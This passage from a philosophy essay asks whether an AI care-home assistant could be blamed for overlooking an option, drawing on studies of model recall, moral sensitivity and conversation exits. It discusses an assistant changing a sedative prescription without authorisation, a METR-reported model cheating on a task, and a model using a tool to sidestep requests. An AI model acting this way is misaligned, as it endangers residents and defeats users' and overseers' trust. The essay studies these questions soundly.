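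A model can be like a carer who can say what Dr Khan does but can't come up with a name when asked who the duty doctor is. This matters for options because a handbook usually names a service and then describes what it is for, whereas someone with a problem has to start with the problem and find the service.

Around the same time, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that a model could memorise a text and still be unable to answer questions about it, unless the training data stated the same facts in several ways. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, pointed out that the problem persists even after training on trillions of words, because most facts come up only rarely. They trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and this helped.

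Researchers often took these results to mean that the models had never learned the link in both directions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, tested whether the models had learned it but couldn't recall it. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and having it either finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage, two in the same direction as the passage and two in reverse.

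Most of the models did worse on reverse questions. When GPT-5 answered without first working through the problem, it recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had stored if the question went in the original direction and 74 per cent if it was reversed. But the models could recognise answers that they couldn't always recall. When the same questions came with four answers to choose from, the reverse ones were no harder, and for nine of the models they were easier.

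The gap in GPT-5 is much smaller than the one in Berglund and colleagues' experiment, but the two aren't directly comparable. Wikipedia facts appear in many other texts, often in both directions, while the invented celebrities appeared only in sentences the researchers wrote.

### Stored but out of reach

Calderon and colleagues sort facts into five groups, which correspond fairly well to the versions of the carer.

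| Group | Can the model complete the original passage? | Can it answer questions without the passage? | Nearest version of the carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | Case B |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | Between cases B and C |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | Case C |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | Case D |
| Encoding failure | No | No | Nobody told her, and she couldn't have worked it out |

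The strongest models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts, and even with thinking, 11 or 12 per cent. Making a model larger mainly improves storage. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model hadn't stored fell from 85 per cent in the version with 1 billion weights to 23 per cent in the version with 27 billion, but recall did not improve as much.

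These figures overstate the difference a little because the standard for recall is stricter than the standard for storage. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as able to recall it only if it gets all four questions right more than half the time. A model that can answer only three of the four therefore counts as failing to recall the fact.

The comparison between well-known and obscure facts avoids this problem, because the tests were the same for both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the well-known facts it had stored and 63.3 per cent of the obscure ones. A duty doctor named in a single care home's handbook is very obscure, so an assistant that learned about him in training could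 easily have stored his details but fail to recall them.

Thinking helped most where recall was worst, and it cut GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2. In models optimised for thinking, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20 per cent of those it hadn't stored. Thinking also made the models' answers more consistent, whereas extra chances to guess should have made them more varied. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored, much as people find a word on the tip of their tongue by going over related ones.

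The carer in case B is in a similar position, since a moment's thought would have reminded them of the doctor. But in the experiment, a question always gave the model the topic to think about. An assistant with a prescription to change could reason at length about the dose and never consider whom to consult. Calderon and colleagues make the related point that a model can use thinking well only if it recognises when its first answer isn't good enough.

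The experiment can therefore distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that has the fact but does not retrieve it. It does not test cases where a model retrieves a fact and chooses not to use it, since the models had no apparent reason to withhold where a band played its first concert.

### Right answers that never come up

Sometimes a model fails to produce an answer however often it tries. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 questions to three small models, asking who had married a certain person, for example, or which company had made a certain vehicle. They collected 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. Then they measured how well various methods ranked the right answers above the wrong ones:

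knowledge = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

Two of the methods used the probability that the model would write the answer, and one used the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The last used a probe trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. The researchers paired each of two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones, giving eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B had a 76 per cent probability of writing "BMW" and about 1 per cent of writing "Volvo". It never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The model was more likely to write the right answer than the wrong one in three of the eight pairs, a score of 0.375. When the researchers asked it to judge the answers,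 it scored 0.625, because it gave the wrong answer "BMW Group" the same 98 per cent chance of being right as "Volvo Buses". The probe got all eight pairs right.

Across the three models, the probe scored on average 40 per cent higher than the best method that used only the model's output probabilities. The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts.

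The models answered 21.2 per cent of the questions correctly when they gave the most likely next word at each step. Accuracy rose to 23.7 per cent when the researchers used the probe to choose from the 1,000 answers, and to 32 per cent when the correct answer was always included. Much of the difficulty was that the right answer never became a candidate. People choosing dinner can also fail to consider an option they know about.

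The probe is a lenient test of what a model knows. It works on the activations that the model computes while reading a question and a proposed answer, so the model doesn't have to think of anything, whereas Tulving and Pearlstone's students had to remember the words. The probe is also the researchers' tool, not part of the model, and the model may be unable to use the information it detects. If a scan of the carer's brain showed slight recognition when she saw the induction sheet, but she sincerely said that she had never seen it, few people would say she *knew* that she could ring the doctor. On Levy's definition, the information would not be personally available to her.

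Still, the experiment shows that 1,000 failures to produce an answer don't establish that a model lacks the information. Even if the assistant never suggested the duty doctor, information about him could still be in its weights. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge which appears to be accessible only through a model's activations may just need the right prompt. The three models that Gekhman and colleagues tested are small, with between 7 and 9 billion weights, because the method takes too much compute to run on large ones. It is not known whether such deeply hidden answers are as common in today's strongest models.

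### Missing what matters in the text

An option in the assistant's instructions is available to it, unlike a fact it never learned, but the assistant could still make little use of that option, as some models did with the coin records in Li and colleagues' experiments. Work on moral judgement raises a similar worry about details that affect what someone should do.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that most tests of moral reasoning make it too easy for a model to identify which details matter and which options there are. Test writers leave out irrelevant details, use words like "steal" that show what is at stake, and often finish with a choice between two courses of action.

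The study began with 12 published cases of this kind. Six models and a group of ordinary people each listed the morally relevant features of a case, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a judgement and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared the responses in pairs, without grading them against a correct answer. Four of the six models identified the relevant features better than the human group did, and none did worse.

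The researchers then wrote 12 new cases without loaded words and with irrelevant details mixed in. This time three of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, did worse than ordinary people at picking out the relevant features. Claude's results imply that assessors would prefer the features it picked out to those people picked out about 53 per cent of the time on the published cases and 41 per cent on the new ones. None of the models did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, which suggests that the difficulty was in noticing what mattered.

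There are other possible explanations. The published cases may have been in the models' training data, so the models could have done well on them from memory. The researchers also compared the models with the best of several human responses to each case, a high standard that professional philosophers didn't meet either. Because the assessors were asked which response was better, the results don't show whether a model missed a feature or noticed it and left it out. Gemini 1.5 Flash was worse than people at picking out features but better at saying what further information would be useful. That could partly make up for the weakness, just as a carer who doesn't notice a name on the rota might still ask whether there is anyone she could ring.

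A larger study from the same group had more encouraging results. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 1,000 cases, each with and without distractions. The distractions were short emotional stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. The researchers used a program to measure how similar in meaning the features a model listed for the two versions were. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed similar enough to pass the researchers' threshold.

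The newer models may be better, but the two studies also tested different things. The 2025 study removed morally loaded language, while the 2026 study favoured cases whose wording most clearly expressed a moral concern, which probably made the relevant details easier to spot. The 2026 method also measures consistency, so a model that misses the same detail every time counts as perfectly consistent. Kilov and colleagues deal with this by relying on earlier evidence that models do well on cases without distractions.

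A high similarity score could also hide a missing option, the omission that matters most here. Two lists that both mention the resident's safety, his dignity and the lack of authorisation would look alike even if only one mentioned that a doctor was on call. Neither study shows how often models overlook options, because both were about the morally relevant features of a situation, not about what else a person in it could do.

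### An exit the model could have taken

*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) studied when models would take the option to leave a conversation, partly because models might have interests that an abusive user could harm. It tested three forms of this option. Models could use a tool described in their instructions, write a particular phrase given there, or answer a question, inserted after their reply, about whether they wanted to continue.

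Researchers ran three models on real conversations between users and earlier chatbots. The models left between 0.28 and 32 per cent of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. The researchers think the true rates are lower, between 0.06 and 7 per cent, partly because models seem more likely to leave when the earlier replies in a conversation came from a different model.

Another reason is that some exits were mistakes. When a user had been asking Qwen2.5-7B to rephrase or translate text, the model sometimes treated the researchers' question as the next text to work on. When a user had forgotten to include a document, it sometimes mistook the question for that document. These mistakes made up about 22 per cent of the model's apparent decisions to leave when asked. We wouldn't say that the assistant had considered a referral if it wrote "refer to the duty doctor" while translating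 a form.

The order of the choices also mattered. On a set of harmless prompts, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B chose to leave 59 per cent of the time when the question mentioned leaving first and 11 per cent when it mentioned continuing first, though it could leave in both cases. This model was unusual in leaving nearly every kind of conversation, but changes to the wording also affected how often other models left. These changes mostly didn't affect which kinds of conversation a model left. Switching between the three ways of offering the exit did, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

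A model may fail to use an option because it has forgotten it. The tool and the phrase appear in the instructions at the start, and Ensign and colleagues note that a model that is poor at using long contexts may forget them by the time it would want to leave. The inserted question avoids this problem because it arrives at the moment of decision. Similarly, a carer is less likely to forget the duty doctor when a colleague mentions him at the bedside than when he was mentioned only at induction. Ensign and colleagues raise forgetting as a drawback of the first two methods but didn't measure how often it happened.

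One experiment moved the question into the instructions and later added only a short reminder to refer to it. If forgetting were the whole explanation, the reminder should have made the model behave as it did with the full question. But the model left a different set of conversations than it had with any of the other methods. The option's position in the context window therefore seems to affect the decision in some way beyond making the option easier or harder to remember.

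Since the researchers always told the models about the exit, no model stayed for lack of information. But the exit rates alone can't show whether a model that stayed overlooked the exit or preferred to continue. Written reasoning gives better evidence. Qwen3-8B's reasoning often mentioned the exit and noted that using it wouldn't affect the current conversation, which the researchers had told the models. A model that mentions the exit in its reasoning and then stays has evidently retrieved the option, so it must have stayed for some other reason. However, a model that understood the exit would do nothing had less reason to take it or turn it down, which weakens the comparison with real choices. Not every model understood this, and Qwen2.5-7B once called the exit tool 13 times in a row before writing the story the user had asked for.

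As a control, the researchers also gave the same model a tool that only produced a random word, and the model used it to avoid answering awkward requests. In its written reasoning, the model described the tool as a way to sidestep the issue. The instructions never mentioned this use, so the model must have worked it out from what the tool did. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the carer in case D, except that the model used what it had worked out.

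### Cheating on a task and admitting it

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported that a model had cheated on a task. When METR asked the model about it afterwards, the model answered that cheating was not what the user wanted.

The model evidently had the information it needed to see the problem. That information could have come from training, the wording of the task or both, and we can't tell which from the answer. We also can't tell whether the user's wishes were active when the model cheated. Perhaps the model had found a way to get a high score and nothing about the user's purpose affected what it wrote, in which case it resembles the carer in case B. Or perhaps it represented that the user would object and cheated anyway, which is closer to case A.

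Asking the model afterwards can't settle this, because the question is itself a cue. By then the model also had a record of its cheating in its context window, which may have made it much easier to work out that the user would disapprove. The same is true of people. If the carer's manager asks her the next morning whether the family would have wanted an unauthorised sedative, she may sincerely say no at once, even if she didn't think of the family during the night.

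Telling a model beforehand not to cheat reduces cheating in some tests but doesn't eliminate it. This may be because models sometimes fail to consider the user's wishes during a task unless reminded. But the instruction might also make the model less inclined to cheat, as a rule can deter someone who already knew she was doing wrong. A model that cheats despite the instruction might have overlooked or disregarded it.

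Evidence from before the act would be more informative. If the model wrote "this isn't what they asked for" in its chain of thought and then cheated, it would be hard to argue that the thought never came up. If it wrote nothing like that, the thought might still have been active, and researchers with access to the activations could look for it in the J-space at the point when the model was deciding how to do the task.

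Even then, they would need to check whether the model represented a better option. Its answer was about what the user wanted, and a model could represent that the user would object without representing anything better to do. Here the better options were to do the task properly, if it was able to, or to report that it couldn't. A model that represented only the objection would be like a carer who knows that she ought not to give the sedative but hasn't thought of using the telephone.

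## What would each view say about a model that overlooked an option?

Language models may not be the kind of thing that can deserve blame. But we can still ask whether the care-home assistant that changed a prescription without referring the request to the duty doctor would meet the epistemic condition for blame if it met every other condition. We have to suppose that the assistant controlled what it did and represented the change as the least bad thing it could do. If it had represented the change as wrong and made it anyway, Zimmerman could blame it whether or not it had thought of the doctor.

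In *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) ask a similar question about AI systems in general. They adopt Levy's 2014 account and conclude that awareness of alternatives is no obstacle to responsible agency. On their view, believing something takes little more than being able to draw inferences from it, report it and act on it, and systems that trade shares already compare the likely results of buying and selling. But a trading system's designers supply its options, whereas the assistant has to come up with the referral itself. Their argument shows that a system can be aware of alternatives, but not that the assistant was aware of the referral on the night in question.

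They also hold that a wrongdoer need only be aware of *one* permissible alternative. The assistant could have declined to change the prescription, and that option may well have been active, since chatbots often decline requests. If so, the assistant could meet even the strict condition in every version of the case. The verdicts below are only about the referral, because it would have brought in somebody who knew what to do.

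### Verdicts on the prescription case

In the table, "yes" means the assistant was aware of the referral in the way the view requires. In every row except the first, the option had no effect on what the assistant did.

| Where the option was | Strict view | Dispositional view | Levy in 2014 | Capacity view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Yes, if still active when it decided | Yes | Yes, if it affected the reasoning | Yes |
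| Instructions | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Training, and a general question would bring it out | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training, and only the handbook passage would bring it out | No | Only if any stored belief counts | No | Probably not |
| Inference only | No | No | No | Yes, if the inference was easy |

The strict view requires the assistant to have the option in mind when it acts, so only the first row can meet it. In that row, if the assistant weighed the referral and rejected it, it is like the carer in case A. If its earlier sentence no longer influenced it when it edited the record, it is more like a carer who thinks of the telephone, gets interrupted and never returns to the thought.

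On the dispositional view, the two training rows are treated like cases B and C, as long as information in the weights can count as belief. The instructions row is harder. If belief is a disposition to act in certain ways, as on several theories that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, an assistant that usually acts on the line about the doctor believed the line even on the night it failed to act on it. But if the coin experiments are a guide, Audi would say the assistant had only a disposition to believe it. Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so he would count an unconscious system with the other dispositions as a borderline case of belief.

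Levy's 2014 condition fails in the last four rows because it requires the information to be guiding the agent as well as easy to retrieve. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller are more generous to AI systems, arguing that such systems can use information in inferences and let it guide their behaviour, but being able to use information this way doesn't mean that an assistant is doing so.

The capacity view is the strictest, particularly when the assistant overlooked something in its instructions. Reading its instructions is about the least we could expect of an assistant, and this one evidently could do it. We could expect much less if it would have thought of the doctor only after seeing the handbook passage. In the last row, the verdict depends on how reliably the assistant makes such inferences unprompted.

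### Where the comparison with the carer breaks down

Researchers can rerun the assistant with a different prompt to measure how easily it retrieves an option it overlooked, which we can only guess about the carer. If they ask what else it could do and it names the doctor in 920 of 1,000 runs, it retrieves that option easily, though they still have to decide which questions count as ordinary cues.

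They can also rerun the night without changing anything. Suppose the assistant refers the request in 700 runs out of 1,000 and changes the prescription in the rest. The difference between a good night and a bad one may then come entirely from the random draws that pick each word. Levy complained that whether people remember something is a matter of chance, and here that would be literally true. Clarke could answer that 700 referrals show a real capacity, just as Carol's reliability with the hot plate does. But Carol's own memory failed, whereas the random numbers came from outside the model. If the software always picked the most likely word, the assistant would do nearly the same thing every time, and we would have to imagine a different prompt to say that it "could have" referred the request.

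Capacity views also need a standard for what the assistant *should* have noticed. Constantinescu, Vică and colleagues (2022), in *Blame It on the AI?*, judge an agent by what it could reasonably know in the context, and argue that an AI moral adviser doesn't meet this standard. Their example is an app that advises a man on whether doctors should try to save his comatose father or let him die and use his organs to save three people. The app depends on what the son tells it, and they think it lacks the personal history that would help a human adviser ask the right questions. Their argument is less persuasive for an assistant that can read the rota and question the carer, but the question of what a reasonable assistant would know remains open.

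When a person overlooks something, lawyers ask what a reasonable person in the same situation would have foreseen. There is no obvious equivalent for a model. If we compare it with a competent carer, we may expect it to know too little about medicine and too much about the building. If we compare it with other models, the standard changes with each new release, and an oversight they all share wouldn't count as a fault. The home could set the standard by writing down what the assistant must check, but then the home would be deciding what counts as the assistant's fault. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) gives a reason to expect this difficulty. It argues that agency is a status people confer within their practices, so examining a system's capacities won't settle whether it has that status.

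Another difference is that the carer can remember a reprimand, while the manager's reprimand to the assistant affects only that conversation, unless the software saves it or the developers use it in training. How much this matters depends on what blame is for. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* distinguishes blame that is appropriate because the person deserves it from blame that is appropriate because it will probably change her. The four views are about deserved blame, which doesn't depend on whether the assistant can learn. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller point out that someone can be blameworthy for an act even if she ceases to exist straight afterwards. If the point is to prevent a repetition, though, the manager should complain to whoever can change the instructions.

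The assistant may also fail to recognise an option as its own. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller describe Marta, who has Covid-19 without knowing it and sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going out with Covid-19. If she doesn't realise that she is that Marta, she still isn't to blame. They think this first-person awareness is the one condition that AI systems might be unable to meet, depending on what it requires. Some philosophers explain it through consciousness, while Sebastián has tried to explain it through the way living things maintain themselves.

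They raise the problem only for awareness of one's own acts, but it seems to affect awareness of options too. Suppose an assistant is trained on a handbook for human staff that describes what carers can do at night. It might represent that *carers* can consult the duty doctor without representing that *it* can. Asking it about night-time procedure wouldn't reveal the gap, so researchers should ask what it could do itself.

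### Could a model deserve blame at all?

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that verdicts like these don't apply to algorithms, because algorithms feel nothing. A moral agent has to respond to moral reasons, and on her account a reason is something that matters to the agent. If a robot carries a woman's shopping because she is struggling, her struggle is only an instruction to the robot, which doesn't know what aching arms feel like. To understand what hurting someone means, an agent must have had some experience of pain. Because an algorithm feels nothing, its "values" could only be items on a list, perhaps ranked by number.

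If Véliz is right, the assistant is never to blame, whether or not it was aware that it could consult the duty doctor. It may represent that the sedative could harm the resident, but on her view it doesn't understand harm, so it isn't aware of the act's moral significance. Her argument doesn't rule out that it could be aware of the option, because knowing that there is a doctor to consult doesn't require feelings. The table could therefore still be right about awareness of the referral.

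Some of her illustrations don't fit language models. She writes that an algorithm that finds vulnerable customers for worthless colleges can't decide to leave its job, and that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it reasons. Language models sometimes do abandon tasks, and they often change their answers when a user argues with them. She could reply that they are still only processing text. She also argues, against people who think that acting like a moral agent is enough, that instructions are poor substitutes for moral reasons. An algorithm told to avoid making people cry, for instance, would refuse to vaccinate children. This is a good objection to relying on a short list of rules, but language models don't work that way.

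*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) denies that consciousness is necessary for the capacities that moral agency requires, including acting, having moral concepts and responding to moral reasons. Levy's 2014 account, which doesn't require any experiences, is closer to this position than to Véliz's. The main question is whether understanding harm takes more than reasoning well about it and giving it weight. A person born unable to feel physical pain can be to blame for hurting somebody, but such a person knows other kinds of suffering, so the case is not a clear counterexample to Véliz's view.

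Others argue about commitment instead of feeling. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that a model doesn't own its outputs as commitments, and that random variation between them isn't choice. The random draw isn't a choice, but if the model does choose, the choice presumably lies in the probabilities it computes beforehand. Keshet also denies that reasons guide those probabilities. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) argues that an AI system can be accountable if its commitments to the relevant norms are strong enough, and proposes testable conditions for this.

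Altehenger and co-authors, building on Arpaly and Schroeder, defend a more modest claim. They argue that what some AI systems do can show the quality of their will, and that these systems can be blameworthy in the sense that their actions reflect on them. On this approach, overlooking the doctor counts against the assistant only if it shows that the assistant gives little weight to the resident. One missed referral is poor evidence of that. Repeated runs would be better evidence because they could show whether the assistant usually neglects safeguards when a user is in a hurry.

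### Whose oversight is it?

Véliz also worries that if people blame algorithms, those who design, commission and run them will escape blame and become reckless. Logically, blaming the assistant needn't reduce anyone else's blame. Constantinescu and colleagues cite Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". But in practice Véliz may be right. According to *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, earlier research found that people tend to blame AI when it serves their interests.

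Developers and deployers can make a model less likely to overlook an option. If the assistant knows of the duty doctor only from training, it may well not recall him, but it wouldn't need to if its instructions mentioned him. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference such instructions make. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks, such as moving money or controlling a smart lock, in which the user's request left out something important. One prompt didn't mention quitting, one told the model that it could quit at any time, and one told it that it *must* quit in certain situations, for example if it couldn't rule out harmful consequences.

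Another language model scored each result for safety from 0 to 3. Mentioning the option raised the average by 0.17, and saying when to use it raised the average by 0.40, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 34 per cent of the tasks under the second prompt and 72 per cent under the third, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the third. To quit, a model only had to end with a message that it couldn't safely go on, so the models could presumably have quit under the first prompt too. The 0.17 is the better estimate of the effect of awareness alone, because an order to quit also changes what the model is trying to do. A deployer who wants the assistant to use the duty doctor should therefore tell it both that he exists and when to consult him.

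Véliz would hold the deployer responsible for the oversight, since she thinks people are responsible for the tools they create and manage. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds the causal argument that the software around a model declares the model's purpose and tools and determines whether to carry out its reply, however inappropriate. The home's software could have held every change to a sedative until a doctor confirmed it, which would have protected the resident even if the model never thought of the doctor.

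Causing an outcome isn't enough for blame, however. The deployer must also meet the epistemic condition. He overlooked an option of his own, which was to write the line. Miller explains that when we trace blame back to an earlier failure, the result must have been reasonably foreseeable at the time, though some philosophers require only that the general *type* of result was foreseeable. A deployer could easily foresee that a model might miss an option that nobody had stated. But Miller has also argued that the person must actually have foreseen the result, and on that view a deployer who never considered the possibility can't be blamed in this way.

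On the strict view, the person who wrote the assistant's instructions may also escape direct blame, for the same reason as the carer. On the capacity view he is more to blame than she is, because he had time to think and no frightened man in front of him, and he could have tested the assistant on night-time medication requests before anyone relied on it. He can't list everything an assistant might do, but whom to ask about medication at night is an obvious thing for a care home to include.

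His fault is clearest in the training and inference versions, where adding one sentence to the instructions might have been enough. In the instructions version he did write that sentence, so if he is at fault, it is for burying it or not checking that it worked. In the chain-of-thought version the assistant had already thought of the doctor, and only a check in the software would have helped.

The carer who typed the request may share the blame. Constantinescu and colleagues think that a good adviser makes its user *more* responsible, because the user knows more about what she is deciding. But this assistant made the change without telling the carer anything. *Diffused responsibility* describes a hypothetical clinician who disagrees with an AI system's recommendation but follows it because the system has always been right. The carer might similarly have assumed that an assistant with access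 to prescriptions wouldn't change one unless somebody had authorised it.
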